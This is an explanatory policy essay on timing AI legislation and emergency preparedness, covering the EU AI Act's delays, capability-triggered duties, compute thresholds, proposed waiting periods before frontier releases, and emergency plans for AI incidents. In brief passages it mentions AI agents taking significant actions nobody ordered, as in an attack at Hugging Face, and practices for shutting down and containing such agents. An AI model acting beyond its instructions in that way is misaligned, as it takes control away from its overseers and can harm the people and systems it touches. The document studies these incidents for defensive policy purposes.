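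This is a good argument for surveillance, respirators, clean air and faster vaccines. Cleaner air would also prevent some ordinary influenza every winter, so it would be useful even without a pandemic. The calculations are less certain than they appear, because nobody has measured how much most of these defences would reduce a pandemic's damage, and because a government that bought all of them would pay more than once to prevent some of the same infections.

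This argument doesn't apply to DNA synthesis screening, which doesn't protect against natural epidemics. Its cost has to be justified by the deliberate misuse, and perhaps some accidents, that it prevents. If screening accounts for half of the 0.85-point reduction, and an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, screening would be worth about $4.3 billion a year in the scenario where AI has made novices capable. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, screening would be worth about $43 million a year, enough to pay many biologists to review suspicious orders.

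## Timing legislation when the capability date is uncertain

Governments can buy respirators and air filters under powers they already have, but most binding rules for AI developers need a new law. A law's lead time has five parts. Officials draft a proposal, and the legislature amends and passes it. Engineers then write technical standards, because a statute usually states duties in general terms such as "appropriate accuracy". A public body hires people who can check compliance. Finally, companies get time to prepare, because legislators usually set the date from which they must obey well after passage.

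### How long the EU AI Act took

The EU has passed its AI Act, but only some of the Act's duties apply so far, and the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in July 2026.

| Stage | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | White paper in February 2020, proposal in April 2021 | 14 months |
| Passage | Proposal to entry into force on 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| Standards for high-risk systems | Requested in May 2023, unfinished in July 2026 | Over 3 years |
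| Staffing | Countries had to name national authorities by August 2025, and many were late | 12 months allowed |
| Start of high-risk duties | Planned for August 2026 and August 2027, now December 2027 and August 2028 | 40 and 48 months after entry into force |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. High-risk uses included recruitment, credit checks and policing, along with AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. A model with many possible uses did not fit this scheme. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed a version that covered general-purpose AI. The Parliament added its own duties for such models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final form that December.

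These late additions took effect in August 2025, before most of the original high-risk rules. One reason is that a code of practice took the place of formal standards. Its drafters finished in about ten months, ten weeks late, whereas the standards bodies had been working on standards for the high-risk rules since 2023.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Two other law firms, CMS and Cobalt, attribute the delay to unfinished standards and guidance, slow national authorities and incomplete systems for certifying products.

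According to CMS, the Commission first proposed that duties for stand-alone systems begin six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and duties for products 12 months after. Both would have begun by the present dates at the latest. The adopted text kept only the fixed dates, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are not ready until November 2027, they will have a month to apply them.

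The Act shows the problems with legislating early and with legislating late. The Commission chose its categories before general-purpose models were in wide use, and legislators set a start date before anyone knew how long the standards would take. Careful companies spent money preparing for August 2026. Meanwhile, recruitment software stayed on sale, and the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

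To prevent the 2026 delay, legislators needed a better estimate of how long the standards would take. A better forecast of AI capabilities would not have prevented it, though it might have improved the 2021 categories.

### Faster routes

California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, just under a year later. Much of the speed came from requiring less of companies. The law needed no technical standards because developers write their own safety frameworks, and existing state offices handle the reports and enforcement. The legislature had also already done some of the drafting for a stricter bill, which was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. Counting from that bill's introduction, the process took almost 23 months.

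In the running example, a law that takes one year would be ready four months after the 10th-percentile crossing date, which is eight months away, but six months before the median date. A law that takes as long as the AI Act did would be years late for both dates.

Governments can act within weeks if an existing law fits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But export controls were not designed for judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that relying on laws written for other purposes builds up problems, as hasty patches do in software. They want Congress to set up an expert agency.

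### Duties that switch on at a capability milestone

Legislators can also tie a law's requirements to AI capabilities instead of a date. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, proposes policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones. Requirements would tighten if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes a similar case for commitments of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". People who expect the danger in two years can support the same commitment as people who expect it in 20, because it requires little until the condition is met.

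If a legal duty begins when models reach a capability milestone, legislators don't have to forecast the date. But companies still need time to do the work, so the milestone has to be well below the dangerous level, as a developer's alert level is. Suppose legislators want companies to finish a nine-month project by the time models can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow about 5.7-fold in nine months, so the duty should begin at about 28 hours. METR's highest figure for a public model in November was already 27 hours.

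Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI reaches concrete milestones, such as completing software projects that take several weeks. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, METR's trend would reach that milestone around May 2027. A government would gain little from choosing the milestone in advance if it started drafting its response only once the milestone was reached.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached the milestone. Anthropic decided for itself that its research threshold had been met, but a company facing expensive duties would have reason to choose tests that its models fail. An independent tester would help, though the company could still challenge the finding in court. A company can also rewrite a voluntary commitment more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. Karnofsky himself led the revision in which Anthropic gave up its commitment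 to pause.

### How a compute threshold ages

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Legislators agreed on that figure in December 2023. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in 29 days and 100,000 in about three days. As developers buy more chips, the threshold covers more models that are far behind the most advanced ones.

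Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it threefold each year, a developer in December 2026 needs only 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, to match a model that needed 10^25 three years earlier. A single threshold can't keep covering both the same abilities and only the leading developers, because the first would require lowering it 27-fold and the second would require raising it.

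The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. California uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and asks a state department to recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

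An agency that can tighten a threshold can usually also loosen it, and the companies it regulates will lobby it to do so. In the United States, Congress would have to clearly grant the power to change thresholds, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

### Expiry dates and rules that tighten in steps

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits an uncertain forecast because a rule against a danger that never arrives will lapse by itself, but useful rules can lapse too. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress restored it about six weeks later in a spending bill. Companies may also put off expensive compliance work if they expect a law to expire.

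Other rules start out lenient and tighten over time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each new version of a model with an auditor and, for a fixed period, use it only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

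An easy first step lets companies and auditors practise before the rule becomes expensive. But if the later steps have fixed dates, setting each date requires another forecast. Companies may also count on delays, since the EU has already postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* prefers a cap on the total risk a company may create, measured by outside assessors, but acknowledges this would take longer to prepare than simpler limits.

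### From the employees' letter to a draft law

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. In effect, the signatories were asking to shorten the lead time for a later decision to slow down, not for a slowdown now.

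Critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down, and why executives who wanted to go slower didn't do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies answer that any of them that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage.

Amodei called for a slower pace in September and published his outline of a law on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

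- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A much stronger model could not help to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
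- Models that reached set capability thresholds could not go further without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and says that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits.

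### Would the wait be long enough?

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The table compares these periods with how long safety work has taken.

| Work | Time it has taken | Within 14 days? | Within 60 to 90 days? |
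|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | 1–2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing an ordinary jailbreak | 1–10 days | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's work on Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release | 27 days | No | Yes |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August report | Nearly 4 months | No | No |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | At least 7 months | No | No |
| Security at about SL4 | Probably 1–5 years | No | No |

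A 90-day wait therefore gives a developer time to test a model and repair safeguards that mostly exist, but not to build new ones or get a thorough outside review. However, Amodei intends the wait to slow AI's improvement of itself. The slower work falls under the fifth part of his proposal, which would hold a model back until its protections were ready.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the wait would slow progress, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the previous AI, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two.

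Anthropic's release dates suggest that successive models could differ only slightly. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. If training runs finish at similar intervals, a 90-day wait would keep researchers one or two models behind.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even six such waits in a row would total less than three months, and he thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks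 an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large developers with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but those costs make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

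Limiting the law to frontier companies addresses much of this objection, if the limit is updated as the technology advances. A fixed compute threshold would gradually cover smaller companies, as Sacks fears. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, because it applies only to significantly more capable models. Testing and auditing could still favour incumbents, since a start-up approaching the frontier would have to pay for them before it had much revenue.

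In September, David Sacks asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company acting alone does not need permission, but companies that agree to slow down together face a legal problem because US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly limiting output. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

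Companies may, however, lobby together for a law. If Congress required them to wait, each company would be obeying the statute rather than a private agreement. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies could use the exemption to delay products or share commercial plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A mandatory wait of a publicly stated length would give them less room to do that.

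### Acting on forecasts or waiting for evidence of harm

People who favor waiting for evidence can point out that legislatures move quickly once the harm is clear. After two collisions between military jets and airliners in the spring of 1958, a US senator introduced a bill to create the Federal Aviation Agency. President Eisenhower signed it three months later, and the agency was fully operating by the end of the year. Legislators knew what had gone wrong, so they had to guess less about which rules would help. The EU, by contrast, based its AI law partly on a guess about which uses would matter and had to revise it before much of it applied. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that anticipated harms justify less restriction than demonstrated ones, which also supports waiting.

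The best argument against waiting for a disaster before legislating is that some harms are too large or too permanent to correct afterwards. Midair collisions killed 128 people over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and 61 people in 1958, the year Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. An engineered epidemic could kill far more people before anyone drafted a bill, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. The Federal Aviation Agency also opened quickly because it took over the staff and rules of an existing regulator. No American agency has comparable experience of supervising AI developers.

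Waiting for evidence has another weakness if AI companies hold most of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof can delay regulation while giving companies little reason to look for problems. They want early laws to focus on producing evidence. This would also help people who prefer to wait, since it would make the first signs of harm easier to see.

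The two sides disagree most about whether the first clear evidence will be a warning or the disaster itself. Legislators can probably learn from early cases of mistakes in hiring software. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself, so there is a much stronger case for acting on a forecast.

### What the new Congress may take up

The new Congress meets in January 2027, after large Democratic gains. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects an appetite for strict AI rules but points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono thinks this leaves room for a narrower law that deals with the main concerns.

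Congress may consider a frontier law like the one Amodei outlines, an expert agency, and Representative Ted Lieu's proposal for an AI "kill switch". It will also have to decide whether federal rules should override state ones. This affects timing because states can act sooner, and a weak federal law that overrode state rules could remove protections already in force. Amodei also supports three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, which may carry over if the current Congress doesn't pass them.

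If Congress moved as fast as California did with SB 53, a bill introduced in January 2027 would become law that September and apply from January 2028. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, so an AI agency created by the same bill would open in September 2028 if it followed that schedule. Both dates are later than early 2027, by which time Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate large-scale AI research.

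In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) starts from a similar forecast and concludes that campaigners should choose targets that can act within 6 to 12 months. He recommends pressing the companies directly, or seeking a law or executive order in California. He would turn to Congress or the president only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. If superintelligence is instead ten years away, people who follow this plan will have neglected slower federal work that could have been finished in time.

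## Measures worth taking in any case and policies drafted in advance

Governments and companies can prepare in two ways that depend much less than a new law does on when a dangerous AI capability arrives. A no-regret measure is worth taking whether the capability arrives early, late or never, so a government can begin it at once. A shelf-ready policy is a law, order or plan that officials draft and test in advance but adopt only if a stated event occurs, so most of its cost comes later or not at all.

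### From climate planning to AI

Climate planners also face a danger whose timing they don't know, with defences that take a long time to build. In *How can decision-makers in developing countries incorporate uncertainty about future climate risks*, Ranger and Garbett-Shiels (2011) assume that nobody can predict with certainty what conditions a country will have to adapt to, and look for ways to make decisions depend less on the prediction.

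One common answer in climate adaptation is to begin with no-regret measures, which Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* defines as those whose benefits outweigh their costs in every plausible future. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions* adds that they must not involve hard trade-offs with other policy aims. Repairing leaky water pipes can qualify, because it saves water now and helps more if droughts get worse.

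A low-regret measure costs fairly little and brings fairly large benefits if the climate changes as predicted. If it doesn't, the planner loses a little money. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *Water Utility Climate Adaptation and Resilience Planning* describes such measures as typically small investments made because of climate change. For example, a city that is replacing a storm drain anyway might pay 5% more for a wider one. Many guides, such as CDKN's *No and low regrets investment options for climate resilience*, discuss no-regret and low-regret measures together, which makes it easy to forget that a low-regret measure can lose money.

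Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in 2003, is a more systematic method. Planners start with a plan, use a computer to test it against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it. A water agency in southern California that tried robust decision-making with RAND found that its plan did worst when rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time, so it could then watch for those conditions.

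The British government has tried a much simpler version for AI. In July 2026 its Office for Science published five scenarios for officials to test their policies against, according to Aldane's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. These tests can reveal a policy that fails in one of the five scenarios, but they may miss failures that require an unusual combination of events.

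Decision theorists define a choice's regret in a given future as the difference between what it yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. The table shows the net benefits, in millions of dollars, of two hypothetical measures.

| Measure | Capability early | Capability late | Capability never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 8 | −1 | 3 |

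Measure A is a no-regret measure by Coastal Wiki's definition because it produces a gain in every future. The label means only that a measure is better than doing nothing. If the government can afford only one of measures A and B and the capability comes early, choosing A leaves it $18 million worse off than choosing B. PANORAMA's *Selection of no-regret adaptation measures* recommends comparing the cost-effectiveness of a no-regret option with that of the alternatives.

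### Testing five AI proposals

Sarma and colleagues separate AI policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. They put technical expertise, testing capacity, systems for tracking capability and international forums in the first group. The table applies the no-regret test to five proposals. In the table, "never" means the dangerous capability doesn't arrive, but people keep using existing AI.

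| Proposal | Early | Late | Never | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Gain, if installed in time | Gain | Gain | No-regret |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Gain | Gain | Small gain | No-regret, if someone analyses the reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Gain | Gain | Small gain | Probably no-regret |
| Government testing capacity | Large gain | Gain | Small gain or small loss | Low-regret |
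| Installing software fixes faster, with less testing | Gain | About even | Loss | Fails |

Disease surveillance is the easiest measure to justify in any case, because natural outbreaks will happen whatever AI does. If the United States bears a quarter of the expected $276 billion a year that pandemics like Covid-19 cost the world, a network costing $125 million a year would pay for itself by cutting the US share by only about 0.2%. But it would not help against an early threat if it took two years to install. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations of this kind may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, so the "early" column depends on a measure's lead time as well as its usefulness.

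Aviation offers a good precedent for reporting AI incidents. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the regulator, with some protection from penalties. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can learn from them sooner. In a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said Britain is considering how AI near misses could be reported (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Reporting takes staff time, and the reports are of little use if nobody has time to read them.

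Whistleblower protection also has few drawbacks. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI workers in May 2025. Even if no dangerous capability arrives, staff can use the protection to report false safety claims. The main risk is that some people may reveal trade secrets or make unfounded accusations. A confidential official channel would reduce that risk.

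Testing capacity is harder to justify if the capability never comes. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who together cost more than £30 million a year if each costs £300,000 including computing. Their tests could show that a proposed restriction is unnecessary, but it would be hard to prove that this was worth the expense every year. The institute also needs access to models before release, and Narayan reports several weeks of talks with developers and the US government to retain it.

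### A proposal that fails once outages count

Criminals attack unrepaired systems with or without better AI, so installing software fixes faster has value in any case. It also carries a risk, because a fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official quoted in Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, blames recent outages partly on updates that companies released without enough testing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

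Suppose a hospital group installs 200 fixes a year and wants to cut the time for each from 30 days to three. The extra staff cost $1 million a year. With less time for testing, 1% of the fixes cause outages, which cost $1 million each, or $2 million a year. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from attacks avoided | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Net benefit after staff costs | 5 | 2 | 1 |
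| Net benefit after staff costs and outages | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Net benefit if the group tries each fix on a few machines first | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The proposal passes if the hospital leaves out the outages and fails if it includes them. If a brief trial costs another $300,000 a year and prevents three-quarters of the outages, as in the last row, the proposal passes again, though only just in the "never" column.

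Official figures for such programmes tend to cover only the benefits. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that AI helped find and address 1,352 "potential" vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code during two British pilots. Attackers might never have been able to use some of them. To apply the test, officials would also need to know what the repairs cost and whether any of them broke a public service.

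### What the label can hide

Whoever fills in the table decides which costs and benefits count. In their case for preparing early, Sarma and colleagues list stronger American leadership in AI as a benefit of testing and monitoring. Many readers in Beijing, and some in Brussels, would not count that as a benefit. A start-up may see incident reporting as a hard trade-off between public safety and its legal bills, and ClimateXChange's definition of no-regret measures excludes those with hard trade-offs. Publishing the table, with the costs to each group, would at least let people dispute the entries.

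Easy measures can also displace harder ones. All five proposals are cheap compared with a data centre built to keep out foreign spies, and none would stop anyone from stealing a model's weights. A minister who had funded them all could still claim to have dealt with AI risk. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit cautions that small steps can be inappropriate when fundamental change is needed sooner. Governments could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the harder projects they have postponed, and the latest date each can start, with every package of easy measures.

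### What a shelf-ready policy needs

Some measures, such as ordering a company to shut down its best model, are too expensive or intrusive to adopt unless the danger is real. Officials can still do most of the work on these measures in advance, and the table lists what they need.

| Needed beforehand | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Officials have to wait for the legislature |
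| Drafted text | Lawyers write the order in a hurry and make mistakes |
| A named decision-maker, with a deputy | Agencies wait for one another |
| A trigger | People argue about whether the emergency has begun |
| Money | Nobody can carry out the order |
| A rehearsal | Officials discover the gaps during the emergency |

The trigger is the hardest of these to write for AI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should tie automatic responses to capability milestones. AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A more modest trigger could require a named official to decide within 48 hours whether to adopt the prepared order, and to explain any refusal.

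### How earlier plans turned out

Britain had a pandemic plan in 2020, but it was for influenza and dated from 2011. In 2016 ministers and officials rehearsed their response to a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country wasn't ready. Much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, partly because officials had switched to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The public inquiry later found that the 2011 strategy was outdated and too inflexible, and that the government had virtually abandoned it as soon as the pandemic began.

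After Cygnus, officials drafted a bill of emergency powers for an influenza pandemic, which they later adapted into the Coronavirus Act. The government introduced the bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The draft applied to the new virus better than the strategy did, presumably because closing schools or bringing back retired nurses requires much the same legal powers whatever the disease.

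Medical researchers had more success. A trial called REMAP-CAP had been comparing treatments for severe pneumonia since 2016, under a protocol that already provided for a pandemic. It enrolled its first Covid-19 patient on 9 March 2020, and later found that two arthritis drugs improved survival. The British trial that established the value of dexamethasone was designed from scratch, but it went from a draft protocol to its first patient in nine days because the National Health Service already had research staff in its hospitals. Keeping capable people in place can therefore matter as much as having a protocol written in advance.

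Some humanitarian funds pay out when a disaster is forecast instead of after it happens. In July 2020 the United Nations released $5.2 million for flooding in Bangladesh under a plan with two triggers. The first, a forecast about ten days ahead, was the signal for aid agencies to get ready. The second, a forecast about five days ahead, released the money. Many families received about $53 each before the water peaked. A later study found that they were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who had not been paid.

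The World Bank's pandemic insurance is an example of bad triggers. Its payout conditions reassured the investors who carried the risk, but made the insurance nearly useless as emergency money. It would pay out on an Ebola outbreak only if at least 20 people died in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but hardly any of them in other countries, so the insurance paid nothing. For Covid-19 it paid about $196 million, but only in late April 2020, after a mandatory 12-week wait.

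### Why prepared drafts tend to win

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that major policy changes happen when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together. These moments, which he called windows, are usually short. A disaster can change the mood overnight, but a good proposal takes months or years to write. The economist Milton Friedman similarly wrote in 1982 that the actions taken in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around".

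In April 2008 two US Treasury officials wrote a short memo, "Break the Glass", on how to rescue the banks if the financial system came close to collapse. It became the basis for the Treasury's $700 billion request to Congress that September. The memo's preferred option was to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of Congress passing the law, the Treasury had decided to buy shares in banks instead. The law gave it broad enough authority to do so, and the preparation still helped.

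Poor drafts also pass more easily in a crisis, because legislators have little time to examine them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and included several surveillance proposals it had earlier declined to adopt. The government later relied on one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorise this, and Congress ended the programme.

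AI companies are preparing for such a window. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. In October the executives thought regulation had no chance of passing yet, but they wanted to shape the laws that American leaders would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI replied that its exercises don't treat any scenario as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

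The companies know the technology best, so their drafts may well be competent, but the companies also have an obvious interest in leaving some things out. Legislators will have a real choice after a disaster only if other people have written drafts too. Publishing those drafts before a disaster would give critics time to find the faults in them.

### AI emergency plans at the end of 2026

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommended that the government prepare with telephone hotlines staffed by AI security experts, auditors inside companies and formal plans for specific scenarios. It also suggested an office that would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the president in an emergency. Giving one office both jobs would help with scheduling, because staff who saw a forecast date move earlier could immediately check which plans were unfinished.

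The table shows how far the main plans had progressed. Most of the AI-specific plans have no public record of a full rehearsal or of use in an emergency.

| Plan | State in late 2026 | Rehearsed? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Cyber Incident Response Plan | 2016 version, with a draft update from December 2024 | Yes, for ordinary cyberattacks | Yes, its coordinating group met over the SolarWinds breach in 2020 |
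| US playbook for AI security incidents | Published January 2025 | Two exercises in 2024 helped to shape it | No public record |
| US practices for incidents with AI agents | Published October 2026, voluntary | Left to each company | Too early to know |
| UK plan for serious harm by AI agents | In development in October 2026 | No public record | No |
| China's national emergency plan | AI security added February 2025 | No public record for AI | No public record for AI |
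| AI companies' own scenarios | Private | Yes, in private | No public record |

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for developers, including preparing staff, shutting down an agent, checking its containment before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but excludes cases where a criminal orders an agent to attack a hospital. The hospital may not know for days whether anyone ordered the attack, so a response plan triggered by this definition could start late.

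It is also unclear who in Washington would be in charge. Under the draft cyber plan, the FBI would lead the investigation and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would give victims technical help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA has guidance for its own staff on responding to major threats. But Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the White House's new AI group had left the agency out. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the companies that run power and water systems.

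Britain's written plans are less advanced, but the government is more open about them. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was "taking the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's reason is that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

China's national emergency plan lists AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 for responding to incidents at generative AI services, nine months after the first draft. The paper recommends that Chinese developers also publish capability thresholds and the security measures they would take at each one, which would give the emergency system grounds to act before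 any harm occurs.

### Plans that go stale

Britain's influenza strategy was nine years old when the government needed it, and the American cyber plan is now ten. AI plans will go out of date faster. A team that rehearsed once a year would face far more capable models each time, and a plan that relies on a developer cutting off access already doesn't work against an open-weight model.

Planners can keep plans from going out of date as quickly by writing them around tasks, such as isolating a network or running a hospital on paper records, instead of around particular models. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, suggests in Matthews's article that businesses work out how they would make phone calls and keep operating with reduced service or none. The answers would be useful after an attack by any model or after a failed update. Planners still need to recheck the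 parts that depend on the models, such as the trigger, at each major release.

### Emergency powers and their limits

A power that officials can use quickly is also easy to misuse. When British prosecutors reviewed charges brought under the Coronavirus Act in its first year, they found every one was wrong, mostly because police had used powers meant for potentially infectious people on other people. Expiry dates offer limited protection because legislatures can renew the powers, as Congress repeatedly did with several PATRIOT Act surveillance powers that were due to lapse in 2005.

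*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes August amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier without naming it publicly. An earlier telecoms law required ministers to designate the supplier publicly first. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, argued that the new powers would let the government "act before a threat materialises", which is what planning from a forecast requires. But the public can't easily judge whether a secret order based on a forecast about AI was justified.

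Lord Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, proposed an AI "kill switch" and a power to shut down data centres during a national security threat (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Shutting down British data centres would not stop a model running abroad, and it could cut off hospitals that rely on them. A rehearsal before Parliament grants the power would show how serious the disruption to hospitals would be.

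On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI-related cyber incidents, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That month Smith (2026), in an opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected to a new clause giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere and make them test their models. The clause was introduced at the last substantive stage for amendments, with probably one day for scrutiny. Smith also cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and attributes this to regulatory friction. If that is right, even a power that ministers never use can delay or prevent releases, and that harm belongs in the "never" column.

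Drafting early can prevent this kind of rush. A government that publishes its emergency clauses a year ahead gives Parliament time to narrow them. The government can also appoint an independent reviewer, as Britain has long done for its terrorism laws, to read the secret orders and report on whether ministers used them properly.
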